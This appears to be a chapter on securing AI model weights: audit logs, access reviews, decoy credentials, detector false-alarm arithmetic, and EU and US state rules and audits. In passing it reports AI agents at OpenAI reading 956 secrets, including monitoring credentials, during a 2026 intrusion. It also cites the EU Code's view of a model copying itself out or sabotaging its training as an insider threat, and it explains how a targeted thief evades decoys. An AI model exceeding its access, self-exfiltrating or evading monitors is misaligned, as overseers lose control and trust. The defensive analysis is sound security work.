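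The log team then has power of its own, so somebody has to record what its members do. The operator can send those records to a smaller log that the cluster administrators run. Each group can then check the other, and neither can edit the record of its own actions. A company with six engineers can't separate the two groups this way and may have to pay an outside firm to hold the second log, which gives another vendor access to sensitive data.

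### Access reviews

In an access review, managers check their staff's access rights and remove those that nobody needs. If an engineer changes jobs at a random moment and the company reviews access every six months, she keeps her old rights for three months on average. Reviewing every month would cut that to about two weeks.

Managers tend to approve everything, because removing a right might break someone's work and leaving it in place does no visible harm. If the audit log shows that an engineer hasn't used a right for 90 days, the system can withdraw it automatically and let her ask for it back. Unused rights then end by default, even if the manager does nothing. Rights for rare emergencies need a different rule, such as the break-glass procedures described earlier.

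Reviewers who check only the permission list would still miss most of the 92 people who can reach the invented operator's weights, so they need the access graph as well. The log can help them test that graph. If it records a read of the weights by an account with no path to them in the graph, the graph is missing an arrow.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password or key that looks real but has no legitimate use. The operator leaves it where an intruder might look, such as a settings file or a secrets store, and sets an alarm to go off if anyone tries it. False alarms are rare because staff have no reason to use it, though an automatic scan that tests every key it finds can trigger one.

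Decoys are more likely to catch a thief who takes many secrets than one who takes a few. If an operator puts ten decoys among 1,000 secrets, a thief who tries 20 at random has about an 18% chance of picking at least one decoy, while a thief who tries them all is certain to. If the store also raises an alarm when someone reads a decoy, it would catch bulk copying before the thief used any of the secrets. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets on 19 July, so even a few decoys of this kind would probably have produced a much clearer alarm than the one the responders were already investigating. A thief who knows which key opens the weight storage and takes only that key would avoid all the decoys.

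The operator can also put a different decoy key in each vendor's support bundle. An alarm then shows which vendor's copy has leaked, perhaps before the vendor knows. The operator should tell vendors about the decoys beforehand, or their security staff may test the keys and set off an alarm.

Alerts need a route that an intruder can't disable, even with the monitoring tool's credentials. Those credentials were among the secrets that OpenAI's agents read.

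### The base-rate problem

Decoys catch only thieves who touch them, so many operators also use software that flags unusual sessions. Suppose an operator has 20,000 privileged sessions a day, one of them malicious. A detector that flags 95% of malicious sessions and 1% of legitimate ones would raise about 200 false alarms a day.

The detector flags 1% of the 19,999 honest sessions, or about 200, and catches an average of 0.95 malicious ones. The share of alarms that are real is

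0.95 / (0.95 + 200) ≈ 0.47%,

or about one in 211. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the staff need 50 hours a day to find that one session. And a malicious session every day is a pessimistic assumption. With one a month, about one alarm in 6,300 would be real, and people who have seen thousands of false alarms are likely to dismiss the next one.

Nearly all the alarms come from honest sessions, so wrongly flagging fewer of those helps much more than catching more thieves. Stated purposes and approvals can reduce these false alarms. When an engineer has to give a ticket number, software can check that the ticket is open, concerns the resource she is using, and was filed by somebody else. Suppose 98% of flagged honest sessions pass this check, and 20% of flagged malicious ones do too, because some thieves will find a suitable ticket to cite. If the operator investigates only the flagged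 sessions that fail the check, 200 false alarms fall to four.

| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Malicious sessions caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 200 | 95% | 0.47% |
| Detector that catches every malicious session | 200 | 100% | 0.50% |
| Detector that wrongly flags 0.1% | 20 | 95% | 4.5% |
| Original detector plus the ticket check | 4 | 76% | 16% |

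The ticket check reduces the alarms to a manageable number, but the operator now misses 24% of malicious sessions instead of 5%. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they were calculated as if flagged honest sessions had tickets as often as other honest sessions. An urgent repair at night may look odd and also lack a ticket. If 20% of the flagged honest sessions failed the check, there would be 40 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms would be real.

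The operator can use the check to decide which alarms to read first without discarding the rest. It can also skip the detector for the most important sessions. If only 50 of the 20,000 sessions touch the weight storage, a person can read all 50 entries every day.

This arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June. To judge such an alert, they need something to compare the activity with, such as a list of the systems the test was supposed to touch.

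### Logs that contain users' data

Detailed logs create a privacy risk. A database command may contain a customer's name, and a log of a support worker's searches shows which customers had problems. The risk is greater in AI services because the evidence of an attack may be in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the raw text of prompts to look for hidden instructions, along with text that the system retrieves from other sources. They don't measure how many attacks this would catch. An operator that followed this advice would have another copy of its users' conversations, in a system that many security staff can search.

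Keeping prompt text out of the main audit log reduces the risk. The log can hold the account, time, size and a hash of the prompt. The operator keeps the text in a separate store, requires a second person's approval to read it, and deletes it after a few weeks. If investigators later find a suspicious prompt elsewhere, they can compare its hash with those in the log. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest hashing retrieved passages to check whether someone has altered them.

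A plain hash doesn't hide short or predictable text. A computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers within minutes and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation and keeping the key away from the people who read the log.

Deleting one user's entry breaks every later link in the hash chain. A common solution is to encrypt each user's text with a separate key and calculate the chain from the encrypted version. To delete the text, the operator destroys the key, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The operator can then keep the record of accounts and times for years.

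### Rules in the European Union

The measures described so far depend on the operator's diligence, so governments have begun to set rules about it. Of the rules compared here, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) gives the most specific measures. Its safety and security chapter covers models that could pose very large-scale risks, such as helping with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign it must still obey the EU's AI Act but may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for these models applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

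Signatories promise to set a security goal that names the attackers they want to stop, including insiders. They agree to restrict account sharing, keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and check at least every six months who and what may access those weights. They also agree to limit how fast data can leave the programs that handle the weights.

The Code comes close to the idea of effective access by requiring signatories to run background checks on employees and contractors who have or "might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased weights, and on those who could change the systems that control access. At the invented operator, that would probably include the 12 people on the list, the 25 cluster administrators and the 15 secrets store administrators. The Code also counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the system or sabotage its own training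 as an insider threat.

The Code's provisions on outside checks are weaker. Signatories agree to independent security reviews "as appropriate" if their own expertise is inadequate, so each company largely decides whether it needs one. They may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim if they justify the change to the EU's AI Office. They must tell the office how their security compares with relevant standards, and the Code gives RAND's report on securing weights as an example. The office may therefore learn which of RAND's security levels a company claims to meet, even if the public doesn't.

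In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe the Code's cybersecurity measures as extensive but argue that the EU relies heavily on companies to regulate themselves. They also doubt that governments can pay for the expertise to check the results. Their article is about AI agents, but the problem applies at least as much to administrator access, where an inspector would have to understand thousands of permissions inside one company.

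### Rules in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply to frontier models, defined as models trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The first was California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), enacted on 29 September 2025. It requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same words. According to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025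 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026.

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Listed measures or equivalents | Publish and follow own practices | Publish and follow own practices | Publish and follow own practices |
| Insiders | Background checks, training, limits on access | Practices must cover internal parties | Practices must cover internal parties | Practices must cover internal parties |
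| Outside audit | Security reviews "as appropriate" | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

None of the three states sets a minimum standard for weight security, so a developer can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and the share is smaller for larger companies, so the law's effect probably depends more on embarrassment than on fines.

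*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must wait for press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. Overly broad permissions are especially hard to discover this way because they usually have no visible effect until someone misuses them. Earlier drafts of New York's law included an outside audit, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped it. The law creates a new state office that can write detailed rules, so New York could still add requirements.

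All three laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, but theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy agency secretly copied a leading model, the theft alone wouldn't meet that definition. Other rules, such as a company's duties to its investors, might still require disclosure. But even after these laws take effect, the lack of public reports of stolen weights will remain weak evidence that none have been stolen, especially since the states keep incident reports confidential and publish only anonymous summaries.

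The laws also apply only to companies that train frontier models, so a company such as Fireworks, which mainly hosts models that others developed, would have no duties under them unless it trained one itself. They concern catastrophes, so they don't directly protect users' conversations, which the states leave to privacy law.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These details come from a version of the bill that predates its signing, so the final wording may differ.

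Each year the developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

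Suppose the invented operator's framework allows only authorised people to read the weights. An auditor who interprets this narrowly will compare the storage system's permission list with the company's records, find the same 12 names on both and report that the operator complied, missing the other 80 people with a route to the weights. An auditor who takes seriously the duty to assess internal controls could find them by asking for the access graph. The bill allows both approaches, so how thorough audits are will depend largely on the first few auditors and on what their profession comes to regard as normal.

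An audit shows outsiders where a company's controls are weak, and their notes would be valuable to a thief. DLA Piper (2026) points out that auditors must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The bill lets developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to read documents on the premises. This is sensible, but a developer with something to hide could use the same rules to make an audit slow and shallow.

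Other governments may follow. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the US government license organisations to audit large developers, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study the idea.

### Support bundles and vendor access in the rules

The weight security provisions in the EU Code and the three state laws do not mention support bundles or vendors' support access, but some are broad enough to cover them. A crash dump that contains weights is a stored copy, so under the EU Code it should appear in the register of locations. If a bundle containing that dump were sent to a hardware vendor, the vendor's server would belong in the register too. Vendor staff who can reach the weights might count as contractors, whom the Code subjects to background checks. In the United States, "external parties" could include a vendor, but a developer decides whether to discuss vendors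 in its framework.

The UK government's voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* addresses suppliers more directly. Under the code, a developer or operator should investigate an outside provider before working with it and make sure that the provider also follows the code. This check might reveal that a vendor has no rule for deleting bundles, but it is less likely to reveal a stolen token like the ones at Drift, because those came from a break-in that Salesloft itself hadn't yet noticed.

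### What a SOC 2 report shows

Companies often ask a software vendor for a SOC 2 report before sharing data with it. The report is an accounting firm's opinion on the vendor's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, although people call it a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls as of a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

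A Type 2 report is evidence that a company performs routine tasks, such as removing the accounts of people who leave. But the company writes the description of the system that the auditor will examine, and it may leave out the research machines that hold its newest weights. A buyer should read that description before the auditor's opinion.

Auditors also test samples. Suppose a company granted privileged access 1,000 times in a year and skipped the approval in 20 cases. If an auditor checks 25 cases at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 40% (1 − 0.98²⁵). If approval was skipped only once, the chance is 2.5%. Sampling is therefore good at finding habitual lapses but likely to miss a single unapproved grant, even though one can be enough for a theft.

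A SOC 2 report also doesn't normally measure effective access, even if the auditor checks every permission.

### What outsiders have published about AI companies

No outside auditor appears to have published in 2026 how many people at a leading AI company can reach its model weights. The outside work on the July 2026 intrusions was mostly about the models' behaviour, apart from CrowdStrike's check of OpenAI's key findings. Cathedral's testers published what they reached in Anthropic's business systems, which is useful, but readers can learn little from it about access to the weights.

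Outside researchers have done more work on what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest at 34% and Cohere the lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

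Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, in which a company's own staff independently check other teams' work. Such staff are best placed to trace the access graph, because they can see the live system and don't have to leave after a few weeks. Stelling and colleagues also criticise vague phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. The EU Code uses "as appropriate" about independent security reviews.

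The scores measure written commitments, so a company with poor controls and a detailed document would score higher than one with excellent controls and a short document. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the standards they chose are demanding for such a young industry. But the vagueness matters more now that three states tie legal duties to these documents. An auditor in Illinois can check a commitment only if it is specific enough to tell whether the company has kept it.

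An operator could promise to keep the number of people with effective access to the weights, meaning those who can reach them without anyone else's help, below a certain figure. The auditor could trace the access graph to count these people, and the operator could publish only the total, which would give attackers little help. If the total fell from 92 one year to 22 the next, outsiders would learn that the controls had improved but not which routes the operator had closed.
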